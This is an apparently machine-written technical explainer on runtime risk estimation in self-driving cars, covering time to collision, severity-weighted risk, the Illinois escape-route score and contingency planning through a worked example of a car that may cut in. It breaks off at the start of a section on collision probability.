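# Estimating Risk at Runtime in Self-Driving Cars: Uncertain Predictions, Road Geometry and Unavoidable Crashes

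## What a runtime risk estimate is made of

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a person. Many times a second, it works out where other road users are, where they will probably go next and which path the car should take among them. A runtime risk estimate is a measure of danger that the car computes during this work, from what it perceives and predicts. Unlike crash statistics, which describe a whole fleet after the fact, a runtime estimate concerns one car at one moment, and it is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to brake or steer.

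Researchers call the car whose risk they are estimating the ego vehicle, and any other road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, an actor. *Watch out for the risky actors* (Jha, Miao and colleagues, 2021) argues that the danger an actor brings depends on the scenario geometry and on how accurately the ego vehicle can predict the actors' trajectories. Scenario geometry is the layout of road, lanes, obstacles and actors, which determines where the ego vehicle can still go. Trajectories are the actors' positions, headings and speeds over time. An erratic cyclist on the far side of a wide road adds very little risk, because the ego vehicle was not going to use that space anyway. If the same cyclist is beside roadworks that leave a single narrow lane, the same uncertainty may leave the ego vehicle no safe path.

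### From sensors to a planned path

Driving software traditionally works in stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates how each object will move up to a horizon, usually a few seconds ahead. It often produces several possible trajectories for one object, each with a probability, because a car near a junction, for example, may turn or go straight on. The planner then chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed.

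Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company now does this. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are technically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. The stages are becoming less separate. Waymo trains its components jointly, and its competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, a trend that a Waymo vice president called risky in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

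In this pipeline, the planner can use a risk estimate to look for the trajectory with the least risk or to reject any trajectory above a limit. A monitor outside the planner can also use one. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes a monitor that computes the "last safe intervention time", which is how long the car can keep following its current trajectory before it must start an emergency response to avoid the predicted danger. In the prototype, that response is automatic emergency braking. Other systems use a risk measure to warn a human driver or to switch the automated mode off.

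### A car that may cut in

The running example in this section uses invented numbers. The ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) in the right lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction and no traffic behind. Car B is in the left lane, 12 m ahead measured bumper to bumper, and drives at 10 m/s. An intent is the manoeuvre an actor is about to make. The prediction software gives B two possible intents, staying in its lane with probability 0.8 or cutting in front of the ego vehicle at once with probability 0.2. A lane change takes either car 1.5 s, and the horizon is 3 s.

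If B stays in its lane, the ego vehicle drives past. If B cuts in and the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second and the cars touch after 2.4 s. The ego vehicle can avoid this by moving into the left lane, which B has just left, if no third car is there and it starts within 0.9 s. It can also brake, and has longer to begin. Its brakes take 0.6 s to build up to 7.6 m/s², so it needs about 3 m of gap to shed the 5 m/s difference and must start braking within 1.8 s of B beginning to move.

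| What B does | Rest of the left lane | If the ego vehicle holds its speed | What else avoids contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Free or occupied | It passes B safely | Braking |
| Cuts in | Free | Contact after 2.4 s | Braking by 1.8 s, or moving left by 0.9 s |
| Cuts in | Occupied | Contact after 2.4 s | Braking by 1.8 s |

Moving left helps only if B cuts in. If the ego vehicle swerves left before B's intent is clear and B stays in its lane, the swerve itself creates a conflict, because the ego vehicle ends up 4.5 m behind B and still closing at 5 m/s. Braking works whether or not B cuts in, so it is the better choice here while the prediction is uncertain. The choice would be harder with a truck close behind the ego vehicle.

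An escape route is any trajectory the ego vehicle could follow over the horizon without hitting anything. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022) bases a danger score on the share of these routes that other actors remove.

### Time to collision and its blind spot

Time to collision, the most familiar measure of danger, needs no probabilities. It is the gap to an actor divided by the closing speed. For B, once it is in the right lane, this is 12 / (15 − 10) = 2.4 s. The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and heading, as *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains. A common rule raises the alarm at 1.5 s or less. Time to collision is easy to compute and interpret, and production systems that brake to make a crash less severe often use it.

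While B is in the left lane, however, it has no time to collision with the ego vehicle, because their paths never meet on constant headings and the usual calculation covers only the car ahead in the same lane. The result is the same whether B will stay in its lane or is about to leave it. If the software treats B as the car ahead only after B has finished changing lanes, 1.5 s have passed and the gap is 4.5 m. The first calculated time to collision is then 0.9 s, already well below the alarm threshold. The ego vehicle can still avoid a crash by braking steadily at 2.8 m/s², but 1.0 m/s² would have been enough at the start. If B is slower, at 5 m/s, the cars collide after 1.2 s, before B has completed its lane change, and the alarm never sounds.

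Two-dimensional versions of the measure exist, but they would register B only once its heading changed. In *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*, Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023) cite earlier tests on crashes between cars following each other and crashes at intersections. Time to collision detected only the car-following crashes, at least 0.7 s ahead. Their own probabilistic method detected both kinds at least 1.1 s ahead.

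A short time to collision does not necessarily lead to a crash, either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in 108 cut-ins. In 93 of them, the initial time to collision was between 0.32 and 2.17 s, shorter than in the running example. Autoware did not hit the other car in any of the 108 tests.

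Other measures make different assumptions about what people will do. Yan and colleagues compared time to collision with two of them on a large set of simulated trips. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric also assumes that other cars carry on as they are, but lets the ego vehicle take evasive action. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric assumes that the other car does the worst it can and the ego vehicle responds as well as it can. This worst-case measure flagged the largest share of the moments that called for an alarm, while the PEGASUS measure had the best accuracy. For B, time to collision and the PEGASUS measure in effect replace the 0.2 probability of a cut-in with 0, and the worst-case measure replaces it with 1.

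### Probability times severity

Risk in the engineering sense does use it. The international standards guide that Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, take as their starting point defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, turn this into a formula that a car can evaluate as it drives:

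R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz

Here z stands for the positions, headings and speeds that determine whether two vehicles collide and how severely. The probability density of each combination is p(z), and the severity of the resulting collision is s(z). The integral covers all combinations in which the vehicles touch. In a simple case, one can instead multiply the probability of each possible collision by its severity and add up the results. If every collision is treated as equally severe, the risk reduces to the collision probability, which is the chance that the ego vehicle and the actor touch.

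Tolksdorf and colleagues demonstrate their method with a severity based on kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. Borrow that idea for the running example, and let contact at a closing speed of 5 m/s count as 1. If the ego vehicle plans to hold its speed, its risk is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With the slower B the closing speed is 10 m/s, the severity 4 and the risk 0.8. For that slower B, a cut-in probability of only 0.05 would be enough to match the original risk. (Real severity also depends on which parts of the cars meet, and the method allows a separate severity function for each pairing of front, middle and rear.)

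Uncertainty about position also affects the risk estimate. A pass with a planned gap of half a metre still has some risk if the car's estimate of the other vehicle's position could be off by half a metre. A planner that minimises risk will therefore keep its distance without a separate rule, and will keep more distance from actors whose positions are less certain.

In the running example, steady braking at 1.0 m/s² from the start brings the risk to zero, but in eight cases out of ten it slows the passengers unnecessarily. If the car waits for better evidence, the braking it needs rises slowly at first, to 1.3 m/s² after half a second and 1.8 m/s² after a full second, and then steeply, to 2.8 m/s² at 1.5 s and more than 6 m/s² at 2 s. The same doubt about B's intent therefore matters far more when little room is left, and a risk estimate that left out the geometry would not reflect this difference.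 Nolte and colleagues note more generally that very cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility, so developers can reduce the risk of an automated vehicle to a tolerable level but never eliminate it.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The 0.2 is the least reliable number in the running example. A real prediction can go wrong for several reasons. The first is that a driver's intent can be unclear. B may drift towards the lane marking because its driver is about to change lanes or is looking at a phone, and no sensor measures a driver's state of mind.

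Sudden manoeuvres are a separate problem because they may be impossible to foresee from earlier behaviour, as when a pedestrian stops halfway across the road or the car in front brakes hard. Jha and colleagues simulated a scene with seven vehicles in which the ego vehicle had the exact position of every other vehicle and predicted their movements with a simple linear model. The prediction error for one car jumped when that car changed lanes and again when it braked in an emergency. They expect such changes to be hard for any model to predict.

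The estimate also depends on what the sensors detect. Bad weather adds noise to measured positions and speeds, a detector can miss a pedestrian who is in plain view, and an actor may be occluded, for example by a parked van. If the software has a rough estimate of its measurement error, it can account for noise by widening the range of positions it allows for. But when an actor is missed or hidden, the software has no object to attach uncertainty to, so it estimates the risk from that actor as zero unless it explicitly allows for what it may have overlooked.

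Even with a good measurement, uncertainty grows with every second of prediction. Puphal and colleagues give each actor a starting spread for measurement error and then, in their refined model, widen the spread along the actor's path in proportion to its speed. Suppose the ego vehicle can locate B to within 0.5 m now (one standard deviation) and the model adds a tenth of the distance B travels. At 10 m/s, the spread is 3.5 m by the end of the 3 s horizon, close to the length of a small car. The spread doesn't grow for a stationary vehicle, so the ego vehicle doesn't treat every car waiting at a junction as a threat.

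The shape of the spread depends on the type of road user. *Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) gives cars and bicycles a long and growing uncertainty in their direction of motion, but does not do so for pedestrians. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) identifies intersections and roundabouts as places where accurate prediction is harder. Road geometry therefore affects risk both by limiting where the ego vehicle can go and by making other road users harder to predict.

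Researchers sort this uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in what actors do, so a better model with the same inputs would not remove it. More training data or a better model could remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limitations. If one in five drivers in B's exact position cuts in, and nothing visible distinguishes those who do, the 0.2 reflects aleatoric uncertainty. If B's indicator has been flashing for two seconds but the training data contained very few lamps of that kind, much of the uncertainty is epistemic. The model may output 0.2 in both cases, and telling them apart requires other methods.

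### Three questions behind "irreducible"

Jha and colleagues want a runtime estimate partly to recognise situations in which risk is "irreducible", so that the car can brake hard or deploy its airbags. The word conflates three questions that can have different answers in the same situation.

Better prediction can, at least in principle, remove the risk where the uncertainty is epistemic. Where it is aleatoric, a better model will not help, although a new input might, such as a camera sharp enough to show B's front wheels turning. In either case, prediction only gives the ego vehicle more time, which helps only if there is a manoeuvre to use it for.

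With B at 10 m/s, a manoeuvre can remove the risk during the first 1.8 s, even if B's intent is wholly unpredictable, because braking works whatever B does. With B at 5 m/s, a lane change takes too long, and braking has to begin within about a quarter of a second of B's first movement. After that, the crash will happen however good the prediction becomes, though braking still makes it less severe.

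Regulators care most about whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it counts a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if that car holds its speed, its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before its front wheel got 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the time to collision at that point exceeds v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed.

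For B at 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 s. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and B is 1.8 m wide, starts centred in its lane and moves sideways at a steady speed, its wheel reaches the reference line after about 0.5 s. The time to collision is then still 1.9 s, well above the threshold, but the cut-in rule does not apply because B has given only 0.5 s of notice instead of 0.72 s. A general clause still requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

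An annex to the regulation contains a model of the careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) gives its parameters. The model driver notices a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to get to the brake, and then brakes if the time to collision is under 2 s. Deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 s. On the assumptions above, this driver starts braking 1.3 s after B begins to move and stays clear of it by about 2.4 m. The same driver hits the slower B before touching the brake.

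Olleja and colleagues ran the model through 38 real near-crashes from cut-ins, all of which the human drivers had escaped. The model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. A second model in the same annex mostly braked much earlier than the humans. Whether a crash counts as "unpreventable" can therefore depend on which of the two official driver models one uses.

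The comparison with a human driver is nevertheless spreading. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules are not yet binding everywhere. After receiving a draft regulation on automated driving systems on 28 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving the countries in its vehicle agreement six months to object.

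The estimate also depends heavily on how early the assessment starts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) separates the ability to stay out of a conflict from the ability to avoid a collision once in one. Most models of a careful driver cover only the last-second reaction. Waymo (2026) has introduced a model called ReD ("reference driver") that can also represent a driver who is unsure what others intend and acts early to avoid a conflict. In the case of the slower B, a driver who reacts only when B starts to move will crash, while one who wonders why B is doing 5 m/s on an open road and slows down before getting close will avoid the collision.

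## Counting the safe paths left: the Illinois escape-route score

Time to collision measures how close one particular crash is. Since 2021, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has been developing a measure that instead counts the safe paths still open to the ego vehicle and treats every path that other road users block as added danger. The group took the idea from experienced drivers, who keep a way out in mind even when nothing is wrong. The measure is promising for a case like car B, which takes up room in the left lane long before it has any time to collision. It is harder to handle cases where the software doesn't know which paths B will block, and the group has proposed more for these cases than it has tested.

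### Risk as a share of lost paths

The definition that Jha and colleagues gave in 2021 compares the ego vehicle's escape routes with those it would have if nobody else were on the road. In the latest version, Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *iPrism*, call the measure the Safety-Threat Indicator and write it in two forms:

combined score = (|T∅| − |T|) / |T∅|

score of actor i = (|T/i| − |T|) / |T∅|

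T is the set of escape routes with everyone present, T∅ is the set on the empty road, and T/i is the set that would be open if actor i alone vanished. The bars stand for the size of a set. A score of 0 means that the other actors cost the ego vehicle nothing, and a combined score of 1 means that no escape route remains. (The 2021 paper prints the per-actor subtraction the other way round, which would give a dangerous actor a negative risk. Later versions correct this.)

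The individual actors' scores need not add up to the combined score. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, the group's 2022 paper, gives an example from Argoverse, a public dataset of recorded driving. On a busy highway, two cars close together in the left lane keep the ego vehicle from merging. The combined score is 0.625, but the two cars score only 0.19 and 0.063. Removing just one car adds few safe paths, because the other still blocks most of the lane.

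The monitor in *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild* (Jha, 2021) added up the scores of all actors and switched the driving software off when the sum passed 0.8. In simulation, it prevented a crash in four of five scenes, acting at least a second ahead. On the Argoverse highway, the sum would be about 0.25, below that threshold, although well over half of the escape routes are gone.

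Dividing by the empty-road count makes different scenes comparable, but it also cancels out part of the scenario geometry. If a wide road offers twelve paths and other actors block four, the score is 0.33. The score is also 0.33 if a roadworks lane offers three paths and an actor blocks one, although the ego vehicle then has two ways out instead of eight. Jha and colleagues name construction zones as places where driving is riskier, yet an empty construction zone scores 0 however tight it is, because the lack of room affects the score only when an actor blocks a path.

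### Where uncertainty was supposed to enter

So far the definition requires knowing where everyone will go. On the road, where these paths can only be predicted, Jha and colleagues proposed that the software draw possible trajectories for each actor from the predicted probability distribution, compute the risk for each draw, and report the mean and variance. About eight draws in ten would keep car B in the left lane, and two would have it cut in.

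The Illinois researchers did not test this step because PyLOT, the open-source driving software in their experiment, predicts only one path per actor, which left no alternatives to sample. They also could not count all safe paths, since motion planning is PSPACE-hard and no efficient general method for it is known. Instead, they ran the planner with and without each actor and used the distance between the two planned paths as that actor's score.

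In the seven-vehicle simulation from the previous section, a car's score depended on how much it affected the ego vehicle's plan, not on how unpredictable it was. When car 208, whose sudden manoeuvres raised the prediction error, braked hard, its score rose only marginally. Cars 209 and 210, which were doing nothing unusual, scored about 6 and 4. (Scores can exceed 1 because they are distances between paths, not shares.) The ego vehicle had already decided to change lanes when car 208 braked, so removing car 209 or 210 from the calculation altered its plan a lot, while removing car 208 altered it little.

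Jha and colleagues conclude that an actor's risk depends on its trajectory, the prediction error and the ego vehicle's own plan. They acknowledge that the dependence on the plan comes from the substitute formula. Jha's dissertation illustrates the problem with a single car ahead on a three-lane highway. Removing that car may change the planned path considerably, even though the ego vehicle had plenty of other choices with the car there. A difference between plans measures how much an actor influences the current decision, whereas the definition concerns how many options the actor has removed.

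The low score for car 208 may have been right, since the ego vehicle was about to leave its lane. But one scene with one predicted path per actor is not enough to show that the score combines uncertainty and geometry as intended.

### From plans to places

Later versions went back to counting. Jha's dissertation divides the road near the ego vehicle into cells and counts those the vehicle can reach safely within a fixed time. The 2022 paper gives an example with twelve cells, all reachable on an empty road. A car cutting in from the left and another driving straight in the right lane together leave nine of them out of safe reach, so the combined score is 9/12, or 0.75. Removing the car that cuts in frees eight cells and removing the other frees one, so their individual scores are 0.67 and 0.08. This ranking makes sense, unlike the numbers from the seven-vehicle scene.

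Both works also describe the sampling step in more detail. The procedure is to draw a trajectory for every actor, compute the score, and repeat both steps to see how much the score varies. But Jha reports only the mean, and the 2022 experiments do not include repeated draws.

iPrism replaces the cells with a reach-tube, the region that all the escape routes together sweep out over the horizon. The calculation runs as follows:

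1. Divide the horizon into short time slices and start from the ego vehicle's current position, heading and speed.
2. For each slice, try several combinations of acceleration and steering angle, including the extremes, and compute where each would put the car.
3. Discard any result that overlaps another actor's position at that time or lies outside the drivable area.
4. Continue from every surviving state until the horizon ends.
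5. Measure the volume of the tube that the surviving trajectories form, and use it as |T|.
6. Repeat without actor i to get |T/i|, and without any actors to get |T∅|.

Step 2 uses a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. In its simplest form, a car with speed v, heading θ and wheelbase L that accelerates at a and steers at an angle φ moves in a slice of length Δt to

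x + v cos θ Δt,  y + v sin θ Δt,  θ + (v/L) tan φ Δt,  v + a Δt

The model leaves out skidding but includes the constraint that a car cannot move sideways without also moving forwards, so an empty space right beside the ego vehicle is not automatically an escape route.

The number of trajectories grows very fast. Six control combinations over ten slices already give about 60 million. Cui and colleagues therefore skip any state that lies very close to one they have already reached. They also limit the controls to constant speed or full acceleration, each with the wheels straight or turned fully to either side, so none of the six combinations includes braking. They report that these shortcuts changed their results only marginally, which is plausible because a braking car mostly stays on ground that a faster car would also cover. For the same reason, braking adds little to the tube's volume,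 even though it is the ego vehicle's best response to car B.

The score also doesn't measure how good each escape route is, so a route that misses another car by a few centimetres counts as much as one that misses it by metres. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to work on it.

The score is good at identifying danger from actors that are not on a collision course. In one Argoverse scene, an oversized vehicle in the next lane sticks out into the ego vehicle's lane without intending to merge. Time to collision does not flag this danger, but the vehicle scores 0.69. In another scene, a pedestrian crossing the street scores 0.72.

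### How early is the warning?

Recorded driving contains few crashes, so Cui and colleagues generated 4,810 dangerous scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They took five scenario types from a report on pre-crash situations by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They say these types cover about 80% of US crashes. Within each type, they varied settings such as distances and speeds. The ego vehicle ran on LBC ("learning by cheating"), an existing camera-based driving program.

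To compare measures of danger, they took the runs that ended in a crash and counted back from impact for as long as each measure stayed above zero. They call this period the lead time.

| Scenario | Crashes with LBC | Lead time, escape-route score | Lead time, time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car overtakes and cuts in | 519 of 1,000 | 2.94 s | 0.00 s |
| A car ahead in the next lane cuts in | 170 of 1,000 | 8.37 s | 0.00 s |
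| The car in front slows to a stop | 118 of 1,000 | 2.22 s | 3.30 s |
| A car hits the ego vehicle from behind | 770 of 1,000 | 1.23 s | 0.02 s |
| Two cars ahead collide with each other | 0 of 810 | – | – |

Averaged over the four types with crashes, the escape-route score gives 3.69 s of warning and time to collision gives 0.83 s. Time to collision gives no warning in the two cut-ins, which confirms the blind spot described in the previous section. In the slowdown, where the danger is straight ahead, time to collision gives over a second more warning than the escape-route score, and the plain distance to the car in front gives even more, at 5.50 s.

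The 3.69 s is weaker evidence than it looks because Cui and colleagues calculated the score from the actors' true future trajectories, which were available in the simulator but would not be available to a car on the road. A score that already includes the cut-in will naturally rise before the cut-in happens, whereas time to collision did not use those future trajectories.

The other reason is that any score above zero counts as a warning, whether it is 0.01 or 0.9, so a measure that never fell to zero would achieve the longest possible lead time. Cui and colleagues report that the combined score is zero about half the time in ordinary Argoverse driving, but they also give its median as 0.09, which would put it above zero more than half the time. On either figure, an alarm that sounded at any nonzero score would be on for about half of an uneventful drive. Even at a threshold of 0.5, it would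 sound roughly a tenth of the time, since the 90th percentile is 0.52.

This probably explains much of the 8.37 s for the second kind of cut-in. The 2022 paper used a horizon of 3 s. If iPrism used a similar horizon, knowledge of the true future cannot explain a warning more than eight seconds before impact. For most of that time, the score was presumably above zero just because a car was driving in the next lane.

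A fairer test would set an alarm threshold for each measure and count the crashes it catches and the false alarms it raises. Yan and colleagues did this for time to collision and two other measures. They varied the threshold, checked the alarms against a separate calculation of whether the situation was dangerous, and analysed examples where each measure failed. The Illinois group has not published such a test for the escape-route score, so the score's false-alarm rate at any useful threshold is unknown.

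There is some evidence that higher scores indicate a greater risk of a crash. In the 2022 paper, the probability of a crash within the next 3 s rose with the score across 1,000 simulated cut-ins. In iPrism, the average score rises as impact approaches in runs that end in a crash, while in safe runs it rises and then falls as the ego vehicle gets out of danger. These results support using the level of the score as a warning, but they don't support the lead times, which don't take the level into account.

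### A controller that learns from the score

The score is also slow to compute. One evaluation took 0.61 s on the group's workstation, while driving software typically replans every 0.1 to 0.3 s. In 0.61 s the ego vehicle in the running example travels 9 m, and its gap to B shrinks from 12 m to 9 m if it holds its speed. Cui and colleagues expect a faster programming language and parallel computation to help. The 2022 paper describes a neural network that estimates which cells are reachable, which cut the time for checking one cell from over 2 s to about 6 ms. On Argoverse, 83% of the cells the network marked as reachable were correct, and it found 87% of all reachable cells.

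iPrism avoids the delay in another way, by using the score only in training. Its controller is a neural network that takes images from three cameras and picks an action: brake, accelerate (in the rear-end scenarios) or do nothing. If it picks anything other than "do nothing", its action overrides that of the driving program. One decision takes 0.012 s. Cui and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. The reward at each step is

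r = α₀ (1 − combined score) + α₁ (progress towards the destination) + α₂ (penalty for intervening)

The α's are adjustable weights. The penalty is meant to stop the controller from braking all the time. While driving, the controller produces no risk figure that a planner or engineer could inspect. The score's only remaining effect is that the controller tends to brake in situations similar to those where the score was high.

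For each type of scenario, the group trained the controller on the example with the highest average score before the crash, then ran it on all 1,000. The table shows how many of LBC's crashes each addition prevented. The last column shows results for a conventional automatic braking system triggered by time to collision.

| Scenario | Crashes with LBC alone | Prevented by the controller | Prevented by the same controller trained without the score | Prevented by braking on time to collision |
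|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car overtakes and cuts in | 519 | 252 (49%) | 3 (1%) | 0 |
| A car ahead in the next lane cuts in | 170 | 167 (98%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |
| The car in front slows to a stop | 118 | 103 (87%) | 102 (86%) | 108 (92%) |

In the rear-end scenarios, the controller prevented 282 of 770 crashes (37%) by accelerating away, and Cui and colleagues consider many of the rest unavoidable. Their headline figure of 67.8% is the average of the four percentages. Pooling the crashes gives a lower figure, 804 of 1,577 (51%), because rear-end collisions make up almost half of the total.

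The results for cut-ins are still striking, and the controller's earlier action seems to explain them. When a car ahead cuts in, the controller first acts 3.73 s earlier on average than the conventional braking system. When a car overtakes and cuts in, it acts only 0.57 s earlier, but that is enough to prevent about half of the crashes. The results do not report how often the controller brakes needlessly, so it is unclear how much of the earlier action comes from recognising danger and how much from general caution.

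When trained without the score, the controller is almost useless in both kinds of cut-in, so the score contributes something. But without it, the reward contains only progress and a penalty for intervening, so nothing directly encourages the controller to brake for a car that is still in the next lane. The experiment therefore compares one danger signal with none. Showing that counting escape routes makes the difference would require a comparison with a controller trained on another signal, such as collision probability.

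The controller also transfers unevenly. The group attached it, without retraining, to a second driving program called RIP, which is designed to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. It prevented 86% of RIP's crashes when a car overtook and cut in, 61% when a car ahead cut in and 71% in the slowdowns. When the group moved the overtaking cut-in to a roundabout, crashes fell by only 19%, from 843 to 686 in 1,000 runs. This is a disappointing result for a method built on scenario geometry.

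The treatment of uncertainty is even more limited. In training, iPrism predicts one path for each actor by assuming that it keeps its present speed and rate of turn. Cui and colleagues justify this by assuming that short-term predictions are correct, and note that computing a reach-tube for every other actor would take a lot of computation. Car B is driving straight in the left lane, so iPrism predicts that it will stay there, which reduces the 0.2 probability of a cut-in to 0, as time to collision also does.

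### Six manoeuvres for car B

The running example is small enough to count the escape routes by hand for both of B's intents. The ego vehicle can keep its lane or move left, and in either case brake at 4 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s², which gives six manoeuvres. It follows the chosen manoeuvre for the whole 3 s horizon. The brakes act at once, there is no third car, and a car changing lanes occupies both. As before, B is 12 m ahead in the left lane and 5 m/s slower, and it either stays in that lane or cuts in at once.

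| Manoeuvre | B stays (probability 0.8) | B cuts in (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, brake | Safe | Safe |
| Keep lane, hold speed | Safe | Contact after 2.4 s |
| Keep lane, accelerate | Safe | Contact after 1.8 s |
| Move left, brake | Safe | Safe |
| Move left, hold speed | Contact after 2.4 s | Safe |
| Move left, accelerate | Contact after 1.8 s | Safe |

On an empty road, all six paths would be safe. If B stays, four are safe and the score is (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33. If B cuts in, four are also safe, so the score is the same. The expected score, which sampling would converge on, is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.33.

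That number would be the same if the probability of a cut-in were 0, 0.5 or 1. The variance is zero because every draw gives the same score. Someone who saw only the mean and the variance would conclude that B's intent makes no difference to the ego vehicle.

It makes a large difference, because B removes a different pair of manoeuvres in each case. If the ego vehicle has to choose now and stick to its choice, only the two braking manoeuvres are safe whatever B does. Counting only those gives a score of (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67, twice the expected score.

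The average doesn't show this because it counts the safe manoeuvres separately in each future and then combines the counts. This assumes that the ego vehicle will find out what B is doing before it has to choose. The difference between 0.33 and 0.67 is the share of manoeuvres lost because the ego vehicle doesn't know. Some uncertainty removes no options. If B were certain to stay in its lane but might be driving at either 10 or 9 m/s, the same two manoeuvres would be unsafe at both speeds, and both ways of counting would give 0.33. An average cannot distinguish this harmless uncertainty about B's speed from the harmful uncertainty about its lane.

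With the slower B, at 5 m/s, the two counts diverge further. If it stays, three manoeuvres are safe (those in the right lane), because braking at 4 m/s² is no longer enough to stay behind it in the left lane. If it cuts in, the only safe choice is to brake and move left at the same moment, which works with 1.5 m to spare. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.57, a middling figure. But not one of the six manoeuvres is safe in both cases, so for a car that has to commit itself now the score is 1. (Harder braking would still work, as the previous section showed, but it is not among the six. The score always depends on which manoeuvres one allows.)

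### What the car can still learn

For most cars in most moments, though, 0.67 is too pessimistic, because the ego vehicle doesn't have to commit to one manoeuvre for three seconds. It can keep observing and react. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) makes this point with almost the same scene, in which a fast automated car overtakes a slow one that may change lanes. A planner that requires a single trajectory safe against everything the slow car might do has to brake and stay behind it, even though the slow car is in another lane. A human driver can see that the slow car cannot block both lanes at once.

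Da's alternative is to plan a strategy, meaning one response for each possible future. Each response only has to avoid a collision in its own future, but the responses to two futures must be identical until the car has had time to tell those futures apart, including the delay in processing sensor data. Da proves that a car following such a strategy will not collide, as long as what happens is among the futures it planned for. This suits driving software, which typically makes a new plan about ten times a second and carries out only the first tenth of a second of each one.

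With B at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle might hold its speed in its own lane for half a second before it detects what B is doing. The gap is then 9.5 m. If B has stayed in its lane, four of the six manoeuvres are still safe. If B has begun to cut in, three are, because accelerating into the left lane now just fails to clear B in time. The expected score after waiting is 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.37, much closer to 0.33 than to 0.67. After a full second, only the two braking manoeuvres are safe if B is cutting in, and the expected score is 0.40. From about 1.8 s, braking at 4 m/s² comes too late, and none of the six manoeuvres is safe if B has cut in.

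Averaging is more defensible here than before, because the ego vehicle chooses its manoeuvre after detecting B's intent. Whether the strategy works then depends on how soon the vehicle detects that intent. With the slower B, the only manoeuvre that handles a cut-in has to start within 0.15 s of B's first movement. Realistic sensing delays make that impossible, so a strategy limited to these six manoeuvres fails too.

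This kind of planning is now a research field called contingency planning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a highway cut-in as one example in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. The planner computes one branch for "cut-in" and one for "no cut-in", and the two share an initial path up to a branching time. While the other driver's intent is unresolved, the planner has to keep both branches feasible, however likely the cut-in is. Zheng and colleagues suggest, for example, treating intent as resolved once one outcome has a probability above 0.95. By that standard B's intent is unresolved, since the likelier outcome has a probability of only 0.8.

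The branching time is also a prediction. If the ego vehicle counts on learning B's intent within half a second but B's driver hesitates for a second and a half, the options it was relying on will be gone. When the intents of several actors are uncertain, they may not all become clear at the same moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) notes that the formulation with one branching time assumes they do.

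The 0.67 figure is right only if the ego vehicle's sensors fail just after it has made its plan. It can then learn nothing more about B and has to follow a single path that is safe in every case. Da calls this "glimpse-and-then-go-blind" and accepts that such a path may not exist. With B at 10 m/s, one does exist, and the car should brake.

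## Collision probability for cars of real size and uncertain position

So far, escape routes have been counted as if car B's position were known exactly. In practice, the ego vehicle can only estimate B's position and heading, because camera, radar and lidar measurements contain noise that tracking software cannot fully remove. Collision probability is the chance that the two vehicles touch, given this uncertainty. It also distinguishes a pass at a few centimetres from one at several metres, which the escape-route score counts as equally good.

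### Counting the positions in which two cars overlap

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, describe the other vehicle by three numbers: how far ahead of the ego vehicle its centre is (x), how far to the side (y), and its heading (θ). In some combinations of the three, the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. If A is the set of all these combinations, the collision probability at a given moment is

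P = ∫ p(x, y, θ) dx dy dθ, taken over A

Here p is the probability density that the tracking and prediction software assigns to each combination. Speed does not appear, because whether two cars overlap at a given moment depends only on their positions and headings.

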